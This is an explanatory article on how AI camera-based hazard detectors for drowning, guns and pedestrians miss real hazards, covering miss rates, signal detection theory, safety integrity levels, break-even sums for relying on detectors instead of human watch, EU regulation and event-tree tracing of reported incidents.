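# Designing AI hazard detectors whose missed detections can kill people

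## How hazard detectors work and what a missed detection is

A hazard detector monitors for a dangerous event and warns people or triggers a protective action when it detects one. The most familiar kind is the household smoke alarm. A newer kind, which has spread over the past decade, uses a machine-learning model to check live video for a swimmer who has stopped moving, a drawn gun or a person in the path of a vehicle. Most of these camera systems only warn, so someone still has to look, decide what to do and respond. How closely that person was already watching depends partly on what they expect from the detector.

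A missed detection, or miss, is a real hazard for which the detector gives no alarm in time to act. A miss at a swimming pool is more likely to kill someone if the lifeguards have come to wait for the alarm instead of constantly scanning the water.

### One event, from camera to rescue

On 10 June, a man had a medical episode while swimming in an outdoor pool in suburban Perth, Western Australia, and went under. The lifeguard patrolling the 14-lane pool did not see it happen. According to *Power of anti-drowning technology on display at Stirling Leisure*, the City of Stirling council's account of the rescue, the lifeguard first learned of the trouble from a smartwatch alert sent by Lynxight, an Israeli drowning detector.

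The system could send that alert only if a camera had the man in view. Pools usually mount the cameras high. In Hamburg, ceiling cameras cover the water and about half a metre of the surrounding deck, so they also capture people falling in, according to Radio Hamburg's *KI für Rettungsschwimmer in allen Hamburger Hallenbädern*. Crowds and glare off the water can obscure swimmers from cameras as well as lifeguards.

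The model then turns the pictures into a score that rises the more a swimmer's behaviour resembles drowning. Posture alone is a poor guide because harmless behaviour can look like trouble. In *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* ("Leisure department plans AI anti-drowning system", 2026), Hong Kong's Information Services Department gives the examples of older bathers who hook their feet on the pool's edge to exercise while their heads slide backwards, and children who hold their breath or dive. The planned system therefore combines several cues, including the swimmer's path and position and whether they keep moving. It treats someone who sinks lower as they swim as suspicious.

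The detector then compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm only if the score is above it. Otherwise, nobody is told of the event. The alarm still has to reach a person. At the Perth pool, the watch showed the swimmer's exact location, with images. Gun detectors often add a review stage before the alert goes out. ZeroEyes, an American supplier, sends suspicious images to a remote operations centre, where staff check them before the alert goes to the police. The whole sequence reportedly takes less than five seconds (Undark, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026).

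People carry out the last steps. The Perth lifeguard set off at once. Meanwhile, another swimmer in the same lane had spotted the man and pulled him to the surface. The lifeguard then carried him to the end of the pool, where colleagues helped lift him out. He recovered fully. The council says the alert sped up the response, which is plausible, but because another swimmer was close by, nobody can say whether the man would have died without the alert.

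### Where detectors are in use in 2026

Drowning detectors are moving from single pools to whole cities. Hamburg began testing one in late 2024, with nine cameras over two basins, and plans to equip all 20 of its public indoor pools by the end of 2027. Its pool operator says no other large German city has gone so far, and that the number of lifeguards will stay the same. Several Australian councils run such systems, and Royal Life Saving Australia offers lifeguards and managers nationwide an online course, *Training in Drowning Detection Systems*. Hong Kong expects its first trials, at two pools, in early 2027.

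Detectors of visible guns are mostly an American product. Omnilert, one of the main suppliers, told Undark that its software runs in more than 600 schools across 50 districts. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which a quarter of district leaders and principals reported AI camera monitoring for threats or fights. Only 157 people were eligible to answer that question. It also covered systems that look for fights, so the share with gun detection is probably lower.

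The most common detector for people near vehicles brakes the car automatically. Many new cars already do this for pedestrians, and a rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, makes it standard on new passenger cars and light trucks. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, which reports the regulator's estimate that the rule will save at least 360 lives a year. Warehouses can buy similar camera-based detectors for forklift trucks, but these usually warn the driver rather than brake.

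Smoke and gas detection is much older. Most homes in rich countries have simple smoke sensors, and refineries and chemical plants commonly use fixed gas sensors. Cameras that detect smoke or escaping gas are newer and less common.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

In an invented example, a lifeguard working alone at a pool misses 10% of drownings, and a drowning detector misses 20%. Another 2% of the detector's true alerts go unanswered. It gives five false alarms a day, while a real incident happens once every two years.

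At any moment there is a hazard or there is none, and the detector sounds or stays silent. An alarm for a real hazard is a hit, and silence during one is a miss. An alarm with no hazard present is a false alarm. Silence when all is well is a correct silence, which researchers also call a correct rejection. The miss rate is the share of real hazards that the detector misses:

miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses)

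The false-alarm rate has the same form, with harmless events underneath: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences).

Suppose the pool's owner could test the detector at three threshold settings on 100 drownings and the 1,000 harmless dives, breath-holds and floats of an ordinary day. These numbers are also illustrative, and the middle row shows the example pool.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
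|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 37 | 1 | 999 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 5 | 995 |
| Low | 94 | 6 | 30 | 970 |

With the low threshold instead of the high one, the detector misses 31 fewer of the 100 drowning swimmers but raises 29 more false alarms every day. The false alarms increase because the scores of drowning and safe swimmers overlap. A child lying still on the bottom for a bet can score higher than a swimmer in the first seconds of trouble, and then any threshold low enough to detect the swimmer will also set off an alarm for the child.

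Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, pictures the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless events and one for real hazards. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, use it to separate two properties that people easily confuse. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves. The criterion is where the threshold cuts across them. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

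d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the middle row, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.005) is −2.58, so d′ is about 3.4. It is also about 3.4 in the other rows, because moving the threshold doesn't change how well the detector can tell drowning from play. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better model, a clearer picture or more informative cues.

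Schools face the same trade-off with the AI-assisted scanners that pupils walk through on their way in. Some districts complained of constant alarms for water bottles and laptops. Administrators told Education Week (2023) that turning down the sensitivity would reduce those alarms but might also let real weapons through. ("Sensitivity" here means the threshold setting, not d′.) Industries where accidents are severe usually prefer too many alarms to too few. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a fail-safe approach in which designers set thresholds very low, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

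### How rarity changes what an alarm means

The base rate is how often the hazard occurs in the place and period being monitored. It greatly affects the fraction of alarms that are correct, but it does not affect d′.

Wiczorek and Meyer gave some of their volunteers an automated aid for spotting faulty products. The aid had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Half the products were faulty, so nine out of ten of its alarms were correct. If the same aid were used on a production line where one product in 1,000 is faulty, it would correctly flag 0.9 of every 1,000 products on average and wrongly flag about 100. Because faults are rarer there, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

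Pools are closer to that production line than to the experiment. The example pool, if it opens every day, has 3,650 false alarms for each real incident. Real pools also report far more alerts than rescues. *From Brisbane to Brimbank* (Banks, 2026) reports more than 3,117 alerts and six rescues at a pool in Logan, Queensland, which introduced Lynxight in November 2024, and 556 alerts and one rescue in a trial in Melbourne. The other alerts may not all have been false, since a lifeguard may look over, see a tired swimmer reach the side and do nothing more. The OECD's *AI System Supports Lifeguards in German Swimming Pools to Prevent Drowning*, a machine-written summary of June 2026 press reports, records no real emergency in Hesse, where several pools use AI cameras.

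The base rate also depends on what counts as the hazard. Royal Life Saving Australia (2024) reports six drowning deaths, 18 non-fatal drownings and more than 7,800 rescues in the country's publicly accessible pools in 2023. Counting rescues gives over 300 times as many events as counting the 24 drownings. A miss rate measured on rescues may not hold for drownings. A swimmer who splashes and shouts may be easier to detect than one who sinks quietly, so a detector's miss rate could be lower for rescues than for deaths.

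### Why misses are harder to learn from

A false alarm becomes apparent when people respond to it. In 2025 an Omnilert system at a high school near Baltimore misidentified a 16-year-old's bag of crisps as a gun. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the response as alleged in the pupils' lawsuit. Eight police officers, several with guns drawn, ran at four boys, then handcuffed and searched them. Someone had cancelled the alert more than ten minutes earlier, but the officers had not seen the cancellation. By the end of the search everyone present knew that the alarm had been wrong, and one officer had named the product on the spot.

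When a detector misses a hazard, it gives no alarm, just as it should when there is no hazard. People learn of the miss if someone else sees the danger or the harm. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old and wounding another student before killing himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school and gave no alarm. The company told Undark that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the detection software. If he had carried the gun through the same corridors and taken it home again, the software would also have given no alarm, and its record would have shown no miss.

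The Nashville case also shows that the model's miss rate is too narrow a measure, because a model cannot detect a gun that its cameras did not capture. The end-to-end miss rate is the figure that matters to the people in the building. It is the share of real hazards that nobody acts on in time, whether the failure was in the camera, the model, the delivery of the alarm or the people who received it.

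The usual ways of improving a detector tend to deepen the imbalance between recorded false alarms and recorded misses. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay blank until the system identifies a gun, so reviewers can reject a false alarm but cannot see a gun the software missed. Education Week (2025) describes a school security system that uses its validators' decisions on alerts to refine the software. Those decisions provide plenty of corrected false alarms but no misses. Pool footage has a similar bias. Under Lynxight's privacy policy for Australia and New Zealand, as Banks summarises it, the operator can send clips of alerts, including false ones, off-site for quality checks and system improvement. It may also send clips of safety incidents that set off no alert, but somebody has to know about the incident first, and the recorder at the pool generally deletes raw footage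 within seven days.

A log of alarms records hits and false alarms, which is enough to work out how often an alarm is right. It doesn't record misses, so it can't be used to calculate the miss rate. Waiting for misses to happen doesn't help much either. With one incident every two years and a 20% miss rate, the example pool would have its first miss after about ten years on average. By then, its staff would have dealt with more than 18,000 false alarms but would still know almost nothing about how often the detector misses an incident.

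Even a recorded alert can be hard to classify as a hit or a miss. In the Melbourne trial, the lifeguard had seen the risk and stepped in before the system generated its alert. This alert would be a hit in a simple count. If a hit requires an alarm in time to act, the classification depends on how much longer the swimmer could have waited for help, which the published figures do not include.

### What people do around a detector

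The supervisor is the person who watches the scene, the detector or both, and is expected to act. Wiczorek and Meyer distinguish two ways a supervisor can follow an alarm system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, since people who have answered hundreds of them for nothing respond more slowly or stop responding. Misses are dangerous mainly because the supervisor relaxes when the alarm is silent.

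Some reliance on a detector is reasonable, since otherwise there would be little point in having one. Complacency means that a supervisor checks less because the automation is usually right. It tends to grow when the automation performs well, and it is hard for an observer to notice because a lifeguard who has stopped scanning looks much like one who is still scanning.

Automation bias means letting automated output replace one's own checking, and it causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a lifeguard overlooks a sinking swimmer because the watch has not buzzed. In an error of commission, the lifeguard leaves the deep end to answer an alert about a child who, as a glance would have shown, was only playing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which draws its cases from driving, aviation and air defence, warns that the bias can lead even knowledgeable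 users to make obvious mistakes.

At the example pool, a lifeguard who keeps scanning and also responds to alerts on the watch has two chances to notice a drowning. If the lifeguard stops scanning and waits for alerts, the miss rate rises from 10% to more than 20%, because it includes both the drownings that the detector missed and those whose alerts went unanswered.

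## Deciding what the detector may be relied on to do

Before a detector goes into use, its owner has to decide what people may stop doing because of it. People might keep watching as before, with the detector only adding warnings. They might leave part of the watch to it, such as the deep end of a pool. Or they might rely on the equipment to respond as well, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone steps into its cell. The same camera and model could serve in any of these roles, but each requires different evidence.

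### Evidence for each role

A detector used only as an extra warning still helps if it misses half of all drownings, as long as lifeguards scan as carefully as before and false alarms don't draw their attention away from the water. The owner therefore needs evidence about the lifeguards more than about the model, such as how soon they notice staged emergencies with the detector on and with it off.

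An owner who hands part of the watching over to a detector needs to know its miss rate for that part. If cameras take over the deep end of a pool, an average across the whole pool may hide a poor result there. When the system fails, nobody is watching the deep end, so somebody must be free to take over. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), a draft international standard for drowning detectors, would require a system to notify its users when it is not working.

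Automatic protection needs the strongest evidence, because people may have no time to step in when it fails. The evidence must cover everything from the lens to the brakes, including how far the machine travels before it stops. The system should fail safe, so that a dead camera or a frozen computer stops the machine. Needless stops are a safety problem too, because workers who lose production to them have a motive to bypass the system.

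A detector's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. A pool may buy a detector as an extra warning, then leave a lifeguard's post vacant for a season because the cameras seem to be working well. The detector has then replaced part of the lifeguards' watch, although nobody has collected the evidence to justify relying on it that way.

### Protection layers and the risk sum

Chemical plant engineers have long experience of deciding how much to rely on each safeguard. They count protection layers, which are independent safeguards that could each stop an accident alone. For a tank that might overflow, the layers could be an operator who responds to a high-level alarm, an automatic trip that closes the inlet valve and a wall that contains the spill. *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, in the engineering magazine CEP, 2017) compares each layer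 to a slice of cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up.

The size of the holes corresponds to the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. This is the chance that a layer fails when a hazard calls for it. A detector's PFD includes its miss rate and the share of hazards that arise while it is out of service. If the layers fail independently, their PFDs multiply:

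frequency of harm = frequency of hazard × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The owner decides what frequency of harm is tolerable, then works backwards:

required PFD = tolerable frequency of harm ÷ frequency of hazard

Suppose a tank would overflow once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, if no protection layer intervened, and each overflow would kill someone. The company will tolerate one such death in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Its protection layers together need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, which is 0.0005. If the operator's response has a PFD of 0.1, the automatic trip needs a PFD of 0.005.

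Engineers group these targets into safety integrity levels, or SILs. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. IEC 61511 applies them to the process industries.

| Level | PFD, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
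| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The tank's trip needs SIL 2. Without the operator, the trip would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3 and usually means more duplicate equipment and more testing. The drowning detector in the example pool misses 20% of drownings, so it doesn't meet even SIL 1. A detector that just reached the 80% pass mark in ISO's draft wouldn't meet it either.

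The right-hand column matters for machines that people approach many times a day. Suppose ten people a day step in front of an automated truck that runs around the clock, and only the detector can stop it. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would miss someone about once every 100 days. To just qualify for SIL 1, it could miss no more than about one person in 42,000.

Safety integrity level (SIL) calculations suit hardware that wears out, such as relays, better than learned models. Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate the rate of random hardware faults but control design errors mainly by following prescribed methods of development and checking. A model that fails to recognise crouching people has something closer to a design error. It will tend to fail whenever someone crouches, so its miss rate depends on how often people crouch at that site, and a miss rate measured in one warehouse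 may be wrong for another.

### Why a human response earns limited credit

Plant engineers usually give an operator's response to an alarm a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. According to CEP, even that figure applies only when the action is simple and well documented, and clear, reliable signs show that it is needed. A poorly performing layer can fail nearly 50% of the time, and engineers should then stop counting it as a protection layer.

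The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and then do the right thing. The article draws on a study of 11 vessel overflows that found common causes of failure at each step. Most failures occur in noticing or diagnosis, and operators much less often know what to do but turn the wrong valve. Stauffer and colleagues also say that operators stop relying on an alarm system when its false-alarm rate reaches only 25%. They consider this rational, because every response takes time from other work, and conclude that neither training nor discipline will stop it.

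At the example pool, more than 99.9% of alarms are false. A lifeguard can check most of them with a glance, which is easier than diagnosing a fault in a distillation column, but has far less time than a plant operator. The illustrative figure of 2% for unanswered alerts is therefore optimistic. Plant engineers usually assume a 10% failure rate for a well-designed alarm.

### When layers fail together

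Multiplying PFDs is correct only if one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. At the example pool, glare and crowds can hide a swimmer from both the lifeguard and the detector, so both may miss more than the 2% of drownings calculated by multiplying the lifeguard's 10% miss rate by the detector's 20%.

Suppose glare affects one drowning in ten. In glare the lifeguard misses 55% of drownings and the detector misses 65%. In clear conditions they miss 5% and 15%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but the share that both miss is now:

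0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0425

That is 4.25%, more than twice the result of simple multiplication, even though neither the lifeguard nor the detector has become worse. These figures are also illustrative.

Two detectors can also fail together if they share a camera, a power supply or a network switch, and two models trained on similar footage may miss the same kinds of swimmer. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the fraction of a device's failures that would also disable its duplicate. If two devices each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. With a beta factor of 10%, the shared failures alone contribute 0.001, ten times as much. Adding a third identical device would barely help, but adding a different kind of sensor with its own power supply and a different view would help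 more.

### The break-even sum

A detector does harm if it leads people to miss more hazards than they would have missed without it. For a pool, the owner can estimate this from three rates:

total miss rate = d × h′ + (1 − d) × r

Here d is the detector's miss rate, h′ is the lifeguard's miss rate on the drownings that the detector missed, and r is the share of true alerts that go unanswered. At the example pool, d is 0.20 and r is 0.02, so the total miss rate is 0.20 × h′ + 0.016. The lifeguard alone misses 0.10 of drownings. The two rates are equal when h′ is 0.42, and above that value the pool is more dangerous with the detector than without it.

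| Lifeguard's miss rate on what the detector missed (h′) | Total miss rate | Average time between missed drownings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6% | 56 years |
| 0.21 | 5.8% | 34 years |
| 0.42 | 10.0% | 20 years |
| 0.70 | 15.6% | 13 years |
| 1.00 | 21.6% | 9 years |

A lifeguard can therefore become much less watchful before the detector does net harm, but the margin is smaller than the gap between 0.10 and 0.42 suggests. In the glare example, h′ is already 0.21 because the detector misses many of the drownings that are hardest for anyone to see. This overlap reduces the detector's benefit, but it can't by itself make the pool more dangerous than before, since a lifeguard who scans as usual still sees the same swimmers. Any relaxation by the lifeguard then raises h′ further.

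With h for the lifeguard's miss rate when working alone, the general break-even point is:

break-even h′ = (h − (1 − d) × r) ÷ d

A detector that misses 40% of drownings has a break-even point of 0.22, which leaves almost no margin in the glare example. One that misses 10% has a break-even point of 0.82. A detector that misses less than about 8% would do better than the lone lifeguard even if nobody watched the water, as long as people still answered 98% of its alerts.

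The share of unanswered alerts, r, has a large effect. If r rises from 0.02 to the 0.1 that plant engineers assume, the break-even point falls from 0.42 to 0.10, and the detector brings no benefit even if the lifeguard stays as alert as before. This is somewhat pessimistic, because the calculation counts every unanswered alert as a missed drowning, and a lifeguard who ignores the watch may still see the swimmer. If the lifeguard keeps scanning, r should include only the alerted drownings that nobody acts on at all.

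### A proposal to cut lifeguards

Suppose the owner of the example pool wants the lifeguard to run the ticket desk and come to the water when the watch buzzes. The lifeguard would then see none of the drownings that the detector missed, so h′ would be 1. A missed drowning would occur about once every nine years on average, instead of once every 20.

A one-year trial would be unlikely to reveal the danger. The chance of a year without a missed drowning is about 90% under the new arrangement and 95% under the old one, so the owner would probably have none to report either way.

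Other pools may propose going from two lifeguards to one, in which case the comparison should be with the two lifeguards working together. If together they miss 4% of drownings (again an invented figure), the break-even value of h′ is only 0.12. The remaining lifeguard would have to be almost as good at spotting the drowning swimmers the detector missed as at spotting drowning swimmers in general, which is impossible in the glare example. A rescue would also leave no lifeguard watching the other swimmers.

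Under ISO's draft, a pool's owner would need a robust risk assessment indicating that safety would not be compromised before using a drowning detector as a reason to reduce human monitoring. National rules would still apply. The break-even calculation can be part of that assessment, but it covers only noticing swimmers in trouble. Lifeguards also warn swimmers, step in before trouble becomes an emergency, and carry out rescues.

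The result is different where nobody is watching. At an unguarded hotel pool with no one else around, h is 1, so even a mediocre detector could save lives if a trained person were close enough to respond to its alarm. The main risk there is that parents will pay less attention to the sign telling them to watch their children.

### Whether machine learning belongs in a safety function

Engineers disagree about whether a machine should ever rely on a learned model to prevent an injury. Michael Bearman, in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), favours safety systems that are independent of the AI steering a robot.

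The technical case for independence is strong where a conventional sensor can do the job. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and stops the vehicle when it detects an object within a set distance. It doesn't need to recognise a person, so an unusual coat or posture makes little difference. Nobody can list in advance every picture that a neural network will misread, but the scanner's makers can list most of the ways it might fail, add self-checks for them and submit the device to an outside body for certification.

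The case for learned vision rests on hazards that such a scanner cannot detect. Many scanners cover a single flat plane near the floor, so they may miss a load that sticks out at head height. A scanner can't tell a worker from a pallet, so in a busy aisle the vehicle must either stop constantly or crawl with a very small protective zone. It also can't recognise that someone walking towards the end of a rack is about to step out. Cars have the same problem at higher speed, since a car that braked for every solid object near its path could not drive through a town. Laser scanners are also no use for detecting a drowning swimmer or a drawn gun.

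Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a conventional sensor, such as the truck's scanner, can prevent the worst outcome. If it can, a designer can use both the scanner and a learned model. The scanner always stops the truck at close range, while the model slows it earlier or warns the driver. A miss by the model then reduces the safety margin, but the scanner can still prevent the collision.

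This design fails if the model can cancel the scanner's stops. A warehouse might allow this to prevent needless halts for pallets, but a worker whom the model mistook for a pallet would then have no protection. The model would therefore need the same integrity as the scanner. Where no conventional sensor can detect the hazard, the layer beneath the model is usually a person, and the break-even sum applies again.

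### Standards for AI in safety functions

The existing guidance allows both designs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It also covers the use of AI to design safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for products.

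A more formal series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will set requirements, which DIN, the German standards body, describes as intended for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The third part will give worked examples. According to Serbia's standards institute, it was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its text could still change. For now, makers who build a learned model into a safety function have to combine the older standards with their own argument that the model is safe enough.

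### European law after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, and it allows software to be a safety component in its own right.

The regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether this covers a model that its maker trains and then freezes before sale. Official guidance may settle the matter, but in October the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions,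 according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. A detector can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment, or because its use is on a separate list of sensitive uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026. Under the new definition of a safety component, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety.

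| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the AI Act's listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

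Under the amendments, the AI Act's technical duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, such as a vision system that stops a robot or a forklift. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. A briefing from the Northern Ireland Assembly lists the subjects these requirements must cover, including risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In the meantime, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements.

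In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to this arrangement. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The automatic brake does not engage, the driver stops just in time, and no record shows what went wrong. The unions fear that AI-specific protections against such failures will be missing until 2028 and may then return weaker. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks, points out that the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in full. The deadline is also the same as for AI safety components in other products, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late. The concern about weaker protections is harder to answer, because nobody yet knows what the new requirements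 will be.

The law is less clear about detectors that only warn people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendments, treats monitoring for situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function, and a false negative, or miss, can count as a malfunction. But the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes a patrol robot in a heating plant from the high-risk category because it can only detect problems and not act on them. It also excludes a system that warns grid operators of coming outages, because that system is one of several precautions and not essential to safe operation. Yet it classifies a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, because an undetected overload could bring down a bridge with people on it.

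The grid example suggests that whether people depend on a warning can matter as much as whether the detector acts by itself. The supplier's description also matters, because the draft guidelines base a system's intended purpose on its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A supplier may sell a detector as an aid to people who keep watch as before, while the buyer uses it to replace some of that watch.

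A pool's detector might fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class even if the pool depended on it entirely. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* does not list swimming pools among the sensitive areas, which include critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. A stand-alone camera system over the water is probably not part of a product that needs outside assessment either. In that case, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the plan to move the lifeguard to the ticket desk, and the decision would rest on national pool rules and the owner's risk assessment.

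## Finding every way a hazard can go unreported

The example pool's owner needs a miss rate for the risk assessment. The supplier's test result for the model is the easiest one to get, but it leaves out hazards that the cameras never capture and alerts that nobody answers. To find these other failures, the owner has to follow a hazard from when it begins until someone reaches the person in danger.

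### Tracing one hazard

The search for ways a hazard can go unreported works best when it starts from the emergency rather than the equipment. An engineer who lists the ways a camera can break will think of the lens, the cable and the power supply, but may overlook a man who faints in a corner that no camera covers.

The owner therefore begins by writing down specific events, each with a person, a place and conditions. For example, an elderly man faints near the steps at four in the afternoon, with low sun on the water. Accident records supply some of these events, and lifeguards can add others because they know where older swimmers rest and where children play out of their parents' sight. Someone then goes to each spot in those conditions while a colleague watches the camera feed, and they ask the same eight questions about every event.

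| Question | How a pool might lose the hazard |
|---|---|
| Does a sensor cover the place? | The corner lies between two cameras |
| Can the sensor see the hazard? | Glare or an inflatable hides the swimmer |
| Does the model recognise it? | The swimmer sinks in an unusual posture |
| Does it belong to a type the designers specified? | The man collapses in the changing area, not the water |
| Does it get through the filters? | The swimmer drifts, which restarts a timer |
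| Does the alarm arrive? | The lifeguard's watch has lost its connection |
| Does anyone notice it? | The lifeguard is breaking up a fight |
| Does help come in time? | The lifeguard is at the far end of the pool |

"Don't know" is a common answer and should be recorded. An owner who leaves that link out of the calculation is in effect assuming it never fails. The answers can also change when the pool moves a camera, hangs a banner or updates the software.

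Engineers call the resulting diagram an event tree. At each link, one branch leads to the next link and the other ends in a miss.

### What the losses add up to

Suppose the owner merges the eight questions into six links and estimates a success rate for each. The rates here are illustrative:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.741

| Link | Success rate | Lost, of 1,000 hazards | Remaining |
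|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor covers the place | 0.95 | 50 | 950 |
| The sensor can see the hazard | 0.95 | 48 | 902 |
| The model recognises it | 0.90 | 90 | 812 |
| It gets through the filters | 0.97 | 24 | 788 |
| The alarm arrives | 0.99 | 8 | 780 |
| Someone notices and acts in time | 0.95 | 39 | 741 |

A model that recognises 90% of visible hazards therefore leads to timely help for only about 74% of all hazards. If nobody else is watching, the end-to-end miss rate is 26%. The first four links alone multiply to 0.79, which is a 21% miss rate. This is close to the 20% miss rate of the example pool's detector, and a supplier could truthfully advertise a similar detector as 90% accurate.

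Even a perfect model would raise the total only to 82%. Covering the whole pool would raise it to 78%, about as much as halving the model's failures would. An extra camera may also cost far less than a better model.

Unlike the calculation for protection layers, this one doesn't require the links to fail independently, but each rate must describe the hazards that reach that link. A supplier may have measured 0.90 on bright, close-up clips, while many of the swimmers in the footage that reaches the model at this pool are distant and dimly lit. The supplier's figure is then the wrong rate to use for this chain, even though it is correct for the supplier's own test.

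The detector has zero chance of bringing help to a swimmer in a corner that no camera covers, so the owner should repeat the calculation for each part of the pool.

### Hazards outside the sensors' view

In 2026 an 83-year-old man drowned at Taipei's Da'an Sports Center, which had installed an AI drowning detector in 2023. The detector gave no alarm. Other swimmers noticed a dark shape on the bottom and lifeguards pulled the man out, but he died in hospital.

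OECD's *AI Drowning Detection System Fails at Taipei Sports Center, Leading to Fatality*, a machine-written summary, gives two explanations that involve different stages of detection. It says the man was in a blind spot, which calls for another camera, and that his movements did not meet the criteria for an alert, which calls for a change to the software.

Two local reports support the blind-spot explanation, but both rely on the account of Taipei's sports bureau. SETN's *砸錢裝AI防溺竟死角未叫！83歲翁溺水亡 議員轟：科技變奪命陷阱* (2026) ("Costly AI drowning system silent in blind corner") reports that the bureau's head told the city council on 8 June that the man had been in a corner where the system could not detect him. *大安運動中心溺斃案 北市：防溺偵防系統未發報* (2026) ("Da'an drowning: city says detection system gave no alert"), from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, also attributes this explanation to the bureau. SETN does not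 mention alert criteria. The courts had not yet established whether the lifeguards had been negligent.

A councillor, Keng Wei, objected that older swimmers spend most of their time in the corners. If so, the share of the water that the cameras cover is the wrong measure. For example, if the cameras cover 95% of the water but one drowning in five happens in the other 5%, they cover only 80% of drownings, and the result of the illustrative chain falls from 74% to 62%.

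Oil platforms and chemical plants have a similar problem with gas. A point detector responds only to gas that reaches it, and wind through an open structure can carry a leak past every sensor. Open-path detectors send an infrared beam across an area, but gas may pass above or below the beam. Engineers therefore distinguish geographic coverage, the share of an area in which the detectors would pick up a gas cloud of a given size, from scenario coverage, the share of likely leaks they would pick up. To estimate scenario coverage, they simulate leaks from particular valves, flanges and seals in different winds, and weight each leak by how often they expect it. A layout can have good geographic coverage and still have no detector downwind of the seal that leaks most often.

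Omnilert's gun detector gave no alarm during the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, and the company and the school district explain the failure differently. In a statement to WPLN News, Omnilert said the school ran the software on about a quarter of its cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The company also believes the student kept the gun hidden until the shooting. District officials said he was too far from the cameras, Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*.

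These explanations suggest different remedies. If the camera pointed the wrong way, the school needed the software on more cameras. If the gun was in view but too far away, it may have filled too few pixels for the model to recognise, and the school needed closer cameras or sharper pictures. If the student hid the gun until he fired, no camera could have given a warning before the first shot. A search or a scanner at the entrance might have found the gun.

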